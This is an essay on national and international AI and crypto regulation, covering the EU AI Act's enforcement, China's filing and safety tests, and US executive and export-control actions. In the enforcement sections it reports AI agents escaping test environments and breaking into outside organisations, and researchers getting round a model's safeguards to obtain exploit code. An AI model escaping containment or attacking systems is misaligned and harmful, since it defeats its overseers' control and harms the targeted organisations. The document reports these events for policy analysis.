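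The review calls cooperation between supervisors "fragmented, inconsistent, and insufficient" for a global market. Authorities use their existing agreements to check licence applicants and pursue offenders, but rarely to supervise a firm together or watch for threats to the financial system. Several agencies may share responsibility within one country, definitions of a crypto-asset differ between countries, and secrecy or privacy laws can prevent authorities from sharing information. The Board recommends, without setting deadlines, that governments first measure how much crypto business crosses their borders and then make agreements suited to that amount.

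### Why refusal cost so little

The Basel Committee publishes assessments of whether its members' rules match its standards. At its November 2025 meeting it approved two on the United Kingdom, covering limits on large exposures and stable funding. But it has no equivalent of FATF's grey list, which harms listed countries because banks' software holds up payments involving them. An unfavourable Basel assessment may embarrass a supervisor, but it has no such effect on payments.

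A list might not have helped much here anyway, because many of the large banks that make a listing damaging are in New York and London. If the United States and the United Kingdom were listed, other countries' banks would have to decide whether to avoid markets they depend on. Avoiding them would probably hurt those banks more than the two governments.

Refusal also puts banks in complying countries at a disadvantage. Suppose one country applies the 1,250% weight, which requires 100 of capital for a bitcoin position of 100, while another country requires only 20. A bank in the first country needs five times as much shareholders' money to do the same business, and it will ask its government for relief. This competitive pressure to relax the rule is strongest when the country that refuses has a large market.

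A standard can be useful without a penalty for failing to adopt it. The Basel Committee completed its main package of bank capital reforms, known as Basel III, in December 2017, and the last parts were due to take effect from January 2023. In March 2026 the Committee reported that about 75% of member jurisdictions had implemented them or would do so shortly, and that the rest had told it their plans. Adoption has been slow, and the 75% includes members that had not yet implemented the rules. Still, most members are adopting a large and expensive set of rules without the threat of a listing, apparently because they want banks everywhere to face similar requirements. The crypto standard lacked that support in two countries whose participation mattered most.

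### The case for the refusal

The two governments' defenders can argue that the rule was out of date before it took effect. The Committee designed it in 2021 and 2022 and completed it the month after FTX collapsed. By August 2025, according to the Financial Stability Board, crypto-assets were worth about four trillion dollars, almost twice as much as a year before, and stablecoins had grown by almost three-quarters to just under 290 billion. The United States had also passed a law on stablecoins used for payments. A token fully backed by short-term government debt carries very different risks from bitcoin, so it is hard to defend giving both the same weight because the token fails one of the conditions for Group 1. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade association, makes a related argument about tokenised securities in a letter to the Committee, *WFE Position on the Targeted Review of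 the Committee's Prudential Standard* (2026), calling tokenisation a natural evolution of capital markets.

Neither country abandoned regulation. American officials have stayed in the Basel Committee, and the president's working group recommended that the United States take part in setting international standards there and at the Financial Stability Board. Mondaq reported that the United Kingdom opened applications for its new crypto licensing regime on 30 September 2026, and the regime takes effect in October 2027. The Committee sometimes treats disagreement as a sign that a rule needs work. At the same November 2025 meeting, it agreed to review the parts of its stable bank funding standard from which its assessments had found several members departing in the same way. On this view, refusing to apply a standard is a rough way to revise one that members agreed to too early.

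The argument is stronger for stablecoins and tokenised bonds than for bitcoin. Bitcoin and other unbacked assets still made up more than 90% of the market's value in 2025, and a higher price does not make a later crash less likely. The Financial Stability Board also attributes much of the market's growth to more permissive regulation, so governments that relaxed their own rules helped produce the "market developments" now cited as a reason to reconsider the international rule. Closer links between banks and crypto-assets make a strict capital rule more expensive, but they also increase the damage that a collapse could do to banks, which the rule was meant to limit.

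It is too early to say whether the refusal forced a needed correction, because the Committee has not yet produced a revised text. If it lowers the requirement for well-backed stablecoins but keeps it for bitcoin, the two countries can fairly claim to have improved the standard. A general reduction would be harder to distinguish from a concession to the members with the largest markets. A small country that had found the same fault would have been far less likely to get the Committee to hurry.

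## The European Union: registration backed by fines

Unlike the Basel Committee, which relies on its members to turn its rules into law, the European Union makes its own law for 27 countries and can fine foreign companies that do business there. Its AI Act, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. The duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the Union's executive, began enforcing them a year later through its AI Office.

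### From the first estimate to release

Suppose a Californian company is planning a new model. It first has to estimate the training compute. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let it work from the number and speed of its chips, or from the design of the model with the approximation

$$C \approx 6PD,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about $6 \times 10^{11} \times 2 \times 10^{13} = 1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. That is above the Act's threshold of $10^{25}$, so the law presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones and poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the Union. The guidelines also count the compute that a developer spends on generating synthetic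 training data, one of the points on which Ball and Ramakrishnan found thresholds unclear.

Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 52*, the company then has two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model reaches the threshold or when the company learns that it will. Developers plan their compute in advance, and the guidelines call for an estimate before the main training run, so the Commission can receive the notice before the model exists. The company may argue in the notice that its model is an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the classification stands.

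The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, or one below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The criteria include benchmark results and the number of business users in the Union, so the Commission can designate small but capable models that a compute threshold misses. A developer that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

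Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, without disclosing trade secrets. The article sets no deadline for the first list, and the Commission does not appear to have published one by December 2026, sixteen months after the duty to notify began. Outsiders therefore cannot check which developers have notified the Commission of their models.

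A developer outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative inside it before releasing a model. The representative must check that the developer has drawn up its technical documents, keep copies for ten years and answer the AI Office's questions. If the developer breaks the rules, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why.

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also test it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. A developer that released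 a model before 2 August 2025 has until August 2027 to make it comply.

### The code of practice and who signed it

The Act sets out these duties in a few lines, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds the detail. A company that signs the code's safety chapter promises to write down how it will manage systemic risk and to give the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the day of release. The chapter also gives signatories two days to file a first incident report if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach and ten for a death.

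According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing the code reduces a company's paperwork and gives it more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the AI Act. The Act also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. The code is meant to serve until European standards bodies write formal technical standards.

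By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada and Mistral from France. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. The company called the copyright provisions overreach and considered other parts harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. None of the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, is on the list.

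Refusing the code is a much smaller step than refusing the Basel standard was, because Meta loses a convenient way to prove compliance but must still follow the Act in Europe. The signatures suggest that frontier developers object less to safety duties than to copyright rules, since xAI accepted the chapter written for the most dangerous models and rejected the two that apply to everyone. However, several of these companies already had similar safety policies, so the chapter added little that was new in principle.

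### What the Commission can and cannot stop

The developer never needs the Commission's approval. The Commission cannot refuse a notification, and the developer can train and release the model without waiting for a reply. The European scheme is therefore a form of registration with testing and reporting duties. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that in October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, but under the Act she can intervene only if she has grounds.

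Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from developers and to evaluate models, either directly or through independent experts. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can then ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The procedural rules for these powers date from July 2026. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can ask for as much access to the source code, the weights and the computers that run the model as the developer's own employees have. They can also require the developer to switch off logs that would show what they tested. Formal proceedings can lead to a fine, and the developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings in writing. In an urgent case, where there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have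 broken the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings.

This last power is the closest the Union comes to a veto. If the Commission used it often, developers might start asking for reassurance before each release, and this could become a de facto licence. But the Commission has to act first and needs evidence of a breach. If the AI Office is overworked, releases therefore go ahead unless it notices a problem in time, whereas an overworked licensing authority would delay them.

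The ordinary penalty is a fine. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*, the maximum is 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with turnover above 500 million euros, so one with turnover of 20 billion could be fined up to 600 million. The Commission can impose a fine for breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly, denying access to a model, or disobeying an order to restrict or withdraw one.

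### Enforcement up to December 2026

The regime's first test came just before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then admitted that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during security tests. Both companies briefed the Commission, which was in talks with them by 31 July, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the Union had learned of the OpenAI attack from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If Benifei was right, the duty to report serious incidents,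 which had been in force for almost a year, did not give the regulator an early warning, perhaps because OpenAI did not think that it covered an accident during testing.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Mätzler is more likely to be right, since his firm represents AI developers in Europe. The AI Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use. It sent a second set of requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office.

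Some of the recipients were Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission did not name any of them, and a request does not imply that a company has broken the law. Not every developer received a request. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. A company can therefore avoid a formal request by cooperating early, which probably saves the AI Office work but leaves outsiders with less evidence of what the office is doing.

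The Commission returned to the summer's break-ins on 9 October, when it held a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on models that had escaped control. By mid-October it had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that each company received two requests in all and that the Commission had their replies by 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since.

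In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. It also reported that the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. There is no public sign that the Commission had fined a developer of a general-purpose model, ordered a model off the market or used its new power to evaluate one. On 2 December it questioned Apple, Google and Meta about apps that create fake nude images, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

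Any case against OpenAI or Anthropic will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption covers the tests. But the Act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that stem from development, and Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the break-ins as a failure of that assessment. The Commission's case would be stronger if the model was already on sale when the test took place. If the lawyers are right, the Act exempts much of the period for which Anderljung and colleagues wanted a development licence.

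The AI Office's capacity also limits enforcement. Before the powers took effect, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission is drawing on the Scientific Panel and specialist firms for the rest of the capacity it needs (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). Central enforcement at least avoids the need for 27 national teams able to judge a frontier model. Member states have been slow with the parts of the Act that they enforce themselves. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission which national office would be their single contact point, though the deadline was the previous August.

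The Commission also has to consider how the US government would react. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, as it had done with European rules on digital markets. Two of the Commission's most prominent targets are American, so a fine could lead to a trade dispute.

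### Has there been a Brussels effect?

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written while the Act was still a draft, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively concluded that both companies and foreign legislatures were likely to follow parts of the Act outside the EU. Among companies, they thought this particularly likely for large American firms selling what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as hiring software. Much depended on how early in production a company would have to split the European version from the others, because an early split means doing most of the work twice.

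That reasoning should apply strongly to frontier models. A developer cannot protect only the European copy of a model from theft, and there is little point in testing the same weights separately for each market, so the companies that signed the safety chapter will probably use much the same procedures everywhere. But it is hard to show that EU rules caused this. Anthropic and OpenAI published their safety frameworks in 2023, before the Act was law, and the code built on practices that leading developers already had.

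The summary of training data is a better test, since outsiders can see whether a company has published one, and anyone in the world can read it online. By this test, the effect is incomplete even inside Europe: a year after the duty began, more than 30 companies had published no summary, although some of them may have had only older models, whose summaries are not due until 2027.

Developers can also respond by keeping a product out of Europe. Meta's licence for the image-reading Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, gave no rights to people or companies based in the Union. OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 but did not make it available in the European Economic Area until later. These cases do not show that the AI Act was the reason. Both decisions came before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, and Meta had earlier blamed unpredictable European regulation in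 general, while it was in dispute with data-protection authorities.

Bertuzzi expected that some advanced models might reach Europe a few weeks late in 2026 while companies completed their compliance work. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes a wait of months for access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. That delay is poor evidence against European law, since concern about those abilities also led the United States to restrict a Mythos-based model through export controls. Whatever the cause, a developer that leaves Europe out does not spread European rules. The Commission's guidelines partly address such exclusions. If a developer clearly excludes the Union and another company builds the model into a product for sale there anyway, that company takes on the developer's duties.

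Others tried to change the timetable. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In September Virkkunen still opposed a delay, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, but two months later the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left the Act's core requirements unchanged, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The lobbying therefore succeeded for high-risk uses, but the Commission's powers over frontier models began on schedule, a week after the law took effect. Nobody can yet test Siegmann and Anderljung's most confident prediction, because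 it concerned the rules that the Union postponed.

Foreign legislatures have borrowed parts of the EU's approach. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that sorts AI systems by risk and sets duties for general-purpose systems with systemic risk, a category that closely follows the European one. Vietnam's AI law of December 2025 also sorts systems by risk. Both suggest European influence, but neither country has a leading frontier developer.

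California, home to several frontier developers, chose a different design. Its law of September 2025, SB 53, sets a compute threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, ten times the European one. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. The reporting duty resembles the European one, but the state cannot order a model off the market, and the maximum penalty is one million dollars per violation.

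## China: filing and testing before public release

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China normally has to wait until officials accept its filing, whereas a developer in Europe can release a model without waiting for an official's answer. The Chinese requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Seven national authorities issued the measures jointly, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). The most important of them here is the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). China has no general AI statute. One has been in the government's legislative plan since 2023, but the legislature had not passed it by October 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

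### Who files, and with which office

Article 17 of the Measures requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms, as the law firm Han Kun explains in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). This category is broad enough to cover almost any chatbot open to the public. A separate filing for large models has since emerged alongside the algorithm filing. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes the algorithm filing as concerned with a service's effects on people and society, and the large-model filing with the technical side of the model.

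The provider applies through its local cyberspace office, and the CAC publishes completed filings in national notices. A company that builds an app on another provider's filed model only has to register the app with the local office and needs no national filing of its own.

Filing formally means submitting documents, but officials decide whether a file is good enough. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing companies' models with batches of questions. An employee of a Hangzhou company told the newspaper that its model failed the first time, for reasons that were not very clear, and that the process took months. Waiting times have probably fallen since. Beijing's officials say one-to-one guidance has cut the average to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

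Foreign companies have to file too. Apple completed the filing for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones, on 8 July 2026, according to ITHome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026). If Apple applied on 16 June 2025, the date contained in the filing number, it waited more than a year. The official records of its newer Chinese iPhones now also list the filing numbers of two models from Alibaba, which supplies some of the features.

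### The test, worked through with numbers

A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets out the details of the security assessment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard is formally a recommendation, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* calls it the de facto benchmark for filing a large model. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei helped draft the standard, and all of them have to meet it.

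The standard lists 31 risks. Eight, including incitement to overthrow the state, pornography and false information, are violations of "socialist core values". Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of personal rights such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and useless answers, matter mainly in sensitive uses such as medical information.

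A company that has trained a text chatbot on ten million documents must have staff read at least 4,000 of them, chosen at random. At least 96% must be free of illegal or "unhealthy" content, so a sample of 4,000 can include no more than 160 bad documents. Software then checks at least a tenth of the data, here a million documents, and at least 98% must pass, which allows up to 20,000 failures.

The company also needs three banks of questions, which it must update every month. The main bank has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. Another has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer. The third has at least 500 that it should not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The company tests the model on random samples from these banks. The results in this table are invented, but the sample sizes and pass marks come from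 the standard.

| Test | Smallest sample allowed | Pass mark | The chatbot's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that people judge | 1,000 | At least 900 acceptable | 930 acceptable | Pass |
| Answers that software judges | 1,000 | At least 900 acceptable | 945 acceptable | Pass |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 285 refused | 288 refused | Pass |
| Questions it should answer | 300 | At most 15 refused | 21 refused | Fail |

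This chatbot fails because it refuses too many questions. Without the last test, a developer could pass by making its model refuse every question related to politics.

The pass marks apply to all the risks together, so a model can do very badly on one of them and still pass. Suppose the main bank contains only the required minimum of 50 questions on terrorism and extremism. A sample of 1,000 would then include about 25 of them, and a model that answered all 25 unacceptably and everything else well would score 97.5%. The refusal test might not catch the problem either. Its minimum is 20 questions per risk, so a sample of 300 from a bank of 500 would include about 12, and a model that answered all 12 and refused the rest would still have refused 96% of the sample. This kind of pass mark is much better suited to offensive language, where a few bad answers do limited harm, than to weapons instructions,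 where a single answer may be enough to cause serious harm.

The company has to reassess the model after an important update. CSET's translators question how far the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release models quickly.

### The count, and the penalties

The CAC's notices make it possible to count completed filings. The figures below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). The April total was calculated by adding the increases that Digital Policy Alert and its following notice give for the first four months of 2026.

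| End of | Filed services | Registered apps using a filed model |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. The simpler track is growing faster, with 224 new apps in September and October. ABC Color points out that these are counts of services, not models or companies. Only a small number can involve a frontier model, since few Chinese companies make one.

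The notices list only successful filings, so nobody outside the government can calculate how often officials refuse a filing or how many companies give up. Most public evidence of enforcement concerns services that skipped the procedure or broke content rules. According to Han Kun, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT in July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, and told their developers that they lacked the permits needed to operate in China.

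In 2025 the CAC ran a national campaign whose first phase targeted unfiled models, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. In Shanghai, officials told 15 large platforms to remove unfiled AI products and the advertisements and tutorials for them. By June, platforms in the city had removed more than 820,000 items and 2,700 AI agents and acted against 1,400 accounts. The same month, officials summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, a companion app whose fictional characters had produced vulgar content. Mondaq finds that penalties across the country have mainly been for content and missing filings. This enforcement record is more visible than the European Union's was by the end of 2026, but none of these cases concerned a model's ability to attack a network or help make a weapon.

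### How far the rules cover dangerous capabilities

The 31 risks in the test standard do not include cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model escaping control. The standard requires developers to look for security holes and hidden backdoors, but these checks protect the model from attackers and do not test what harm the model could do to others.

China began to address these dangers in other documents. In October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to cover monitoring and assessing AI risks, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A month earlier, TC260, the technical committee that prepared the test standard, had published a guide to emergencies in generative AI services. Under the guide, providers should report some incidents immediately, such as those affecting more than 10,000 users. But the serious incidents that Mondaq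 mentions from the guide are grave violations of socialist core values and large data leaks, so even the emergency rules focus first on content and data.

Official concern became much more explicit in 2026. In May the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and requires developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour. The authorities have also started drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety, according to The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance against frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

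Two weeks later TC260 published a new edition of its general guidance on AI risk, prepared under the CAC's direction. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns of automated cyberattacks and of models that improve themselves faster than people can foresee or control. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary, the framework sorts risks into five levels. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and requiring a person's approval for high-risk actions. The commentary also notes the breadth of the list of risks, which includes catastrophic misuse, threats to official ideology and other countries' export controls.

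The framework is guidance, and a provider can still complete its filing without testing for any of these dangers. Biology is probably the largest gap, because the new agent rules do not cover it. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November 2026 that models' biological abilities would soon be good enough to do harm. That month Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent staff contributed to the report, which the World Internet Conference published, but its recommendations are not binding.

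### Internal use, exports and published weights

The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public are exempt. A developer can therefore train a model of any size without filing if it uses the model only in-house or sells the service only to customers outside mainland China. In August 2025 the government proposed ethics rules that would extend to research. They would require expert review of some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems, but not testing of the finished model.

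The Measures do not clearly cover the publication of model weights. A company that runs a public chatbot in China on downloaded weights must file, but a developer that only posts the weights is arguably not providing a service. This gap matters because most leading Chinese developers publish their weights. In August 2026 Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 got around the barriers of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Tribune. The Chinese question banks would not have revealed that ability.

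The commerce and science ministries have since moved to close part of the gap, through export law. On 16 October 2026 they proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a developer would need a licence to export the weights or core private technology of a model that meets any one of three tests:

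- its training used at least $10^{26}$ FLOP;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance or use.

No Chinese model would meet the compute test yet. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is above the European threshold but a fifth of the proposed Chinese one. Four Chinese models already exceed two trillion parameters. The top-ten test is the most flexible and the least predictable, since rankings differ and the draft does not specify which one to use.

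The draft goes beyond licensing for the most dangerous systems. As Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, it would ban the export of AI that is highly successful at writing and running malicious code, escaping test environments or copying itself. The commerce ministry gave safety reasons, including the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control. But ChinaTalk's analysts think the controls on frontier models are primarily meant to protect Chinese intellectual property, and a rule written for that purpose may not address dangerous uses inside China.

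It is unclear how strict the licence would be. Technology already public would be exempt, and exports of open-source AI could receive automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Colville asks whether the result will be real control or just more paperwork. But exporters already have to register, because that part of the announcement took effect immediately.

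Developers seem to have reacted before the ministries finalized the rule. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' offensive cyber abilities. The timing suggests that the draft rule played a part, but American companies had been restricting their most capable cyber models for months, and Chinese developers may have had the same worries.

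### A working licence, or a system for controlling speech?

China arguably has the world's most complete licensing requirement for releasing AI models. The CAC has processed more than a thousand services, and even Apple had to go through the procedure. App stores and platforms remove products that have not gone through it. Unlike the European Commission, the CAC can hold up a release by not accepting a filing. It regularly publishes the services it has accepted. Chinese developers have come close to the American frontier under this procedure, although early critics of licensing might have expected it to stop them.

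The many approvals show that the offices are busy, but they show little about how hard the test is, which can't be checked without a count of refusals. Companies write the question banks themselves. Officials examine speech most closely, so a model that could break into a power company's network would pass if it answered questions about Chinese history correctly. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had removed about 960,000 items of illegal or harmful AI content in three months, according to a summary in 24.KG's *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта*. Some of the content rules, such as those on privacy and discrimination, would be uncontroversial elsewhere.

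China has shown that local offices can check public AI services at scale, which supports the first reading. But the second reading is right about the test, because China has not shown that these offices can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous. That takes longer tests and scarcer expertise than checking a sample of a thousand answers. The government could add such tests to the existing procedure, and the agent standard may be a first step. China also had a motive that most governments lack, because it already wanted to control what people read online. It had an internet regulator with local offices to do the work.

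No other state appears to have copied the Chinese procedure. Its political test makes it unattractive to democracies, and a government without control over app stores and foreign websites would struggle to enforce it. The clearest case of borrowing is by China, whose proposed export threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP is the same as the one in President Biden's 2023 order and California's SB 53. China's commerce ministry said it had consulted international practice when drafting the list.

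## The United States: a voluntary review that works like a licence

President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced the threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP and required some developers to report to the federal government. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. After that, federal officials tested frontier models only by agreement with their developers. But in June 2026, a Commerce Department order led one company to withdraw two models, and another company held back a launch until officials approved it. Yet Trump had just signed an executive order stating that its review of new models did not authorise a licensing requirement.

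### The order of 2 June

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model capable of hacking, and declined to release it to the public, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). The White House then drafted an executive order. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a weaker version in private on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, called that version a workable starting point.

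The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to prepare a voluntary framework and a classified set of tests that measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give officials access to it for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose "trusted partners" that will receive it early.

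The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to those partners, so a company planning to supply its partners on 1 October would give officials access on 1 September at the earliest. The order sets no waiting period between release to partners and release to the public, and it gives officials no power to stop a release if they find something alarming. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen would not bring it within the review.

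Under one clause of the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the clause applies only to that section. Another part of the order preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### Eighteen days under an export licence

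Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

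On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, because American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

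The department relied on two legal provisions. One lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets it tell a particular company that it needs a licence because the company's product might reach a foreign military-intelligence service. Mayer Brown calls both uses novel. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it did not clearly have that power. The military-intelligence provision is tied to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the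 letter.

Anthropic complied but disagreed. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. The company argued that recalling models for that would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight that the company tested could reproduce the exploit. The government has not published its own evidence, so most of what is known about the danger comes from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from playing it down.

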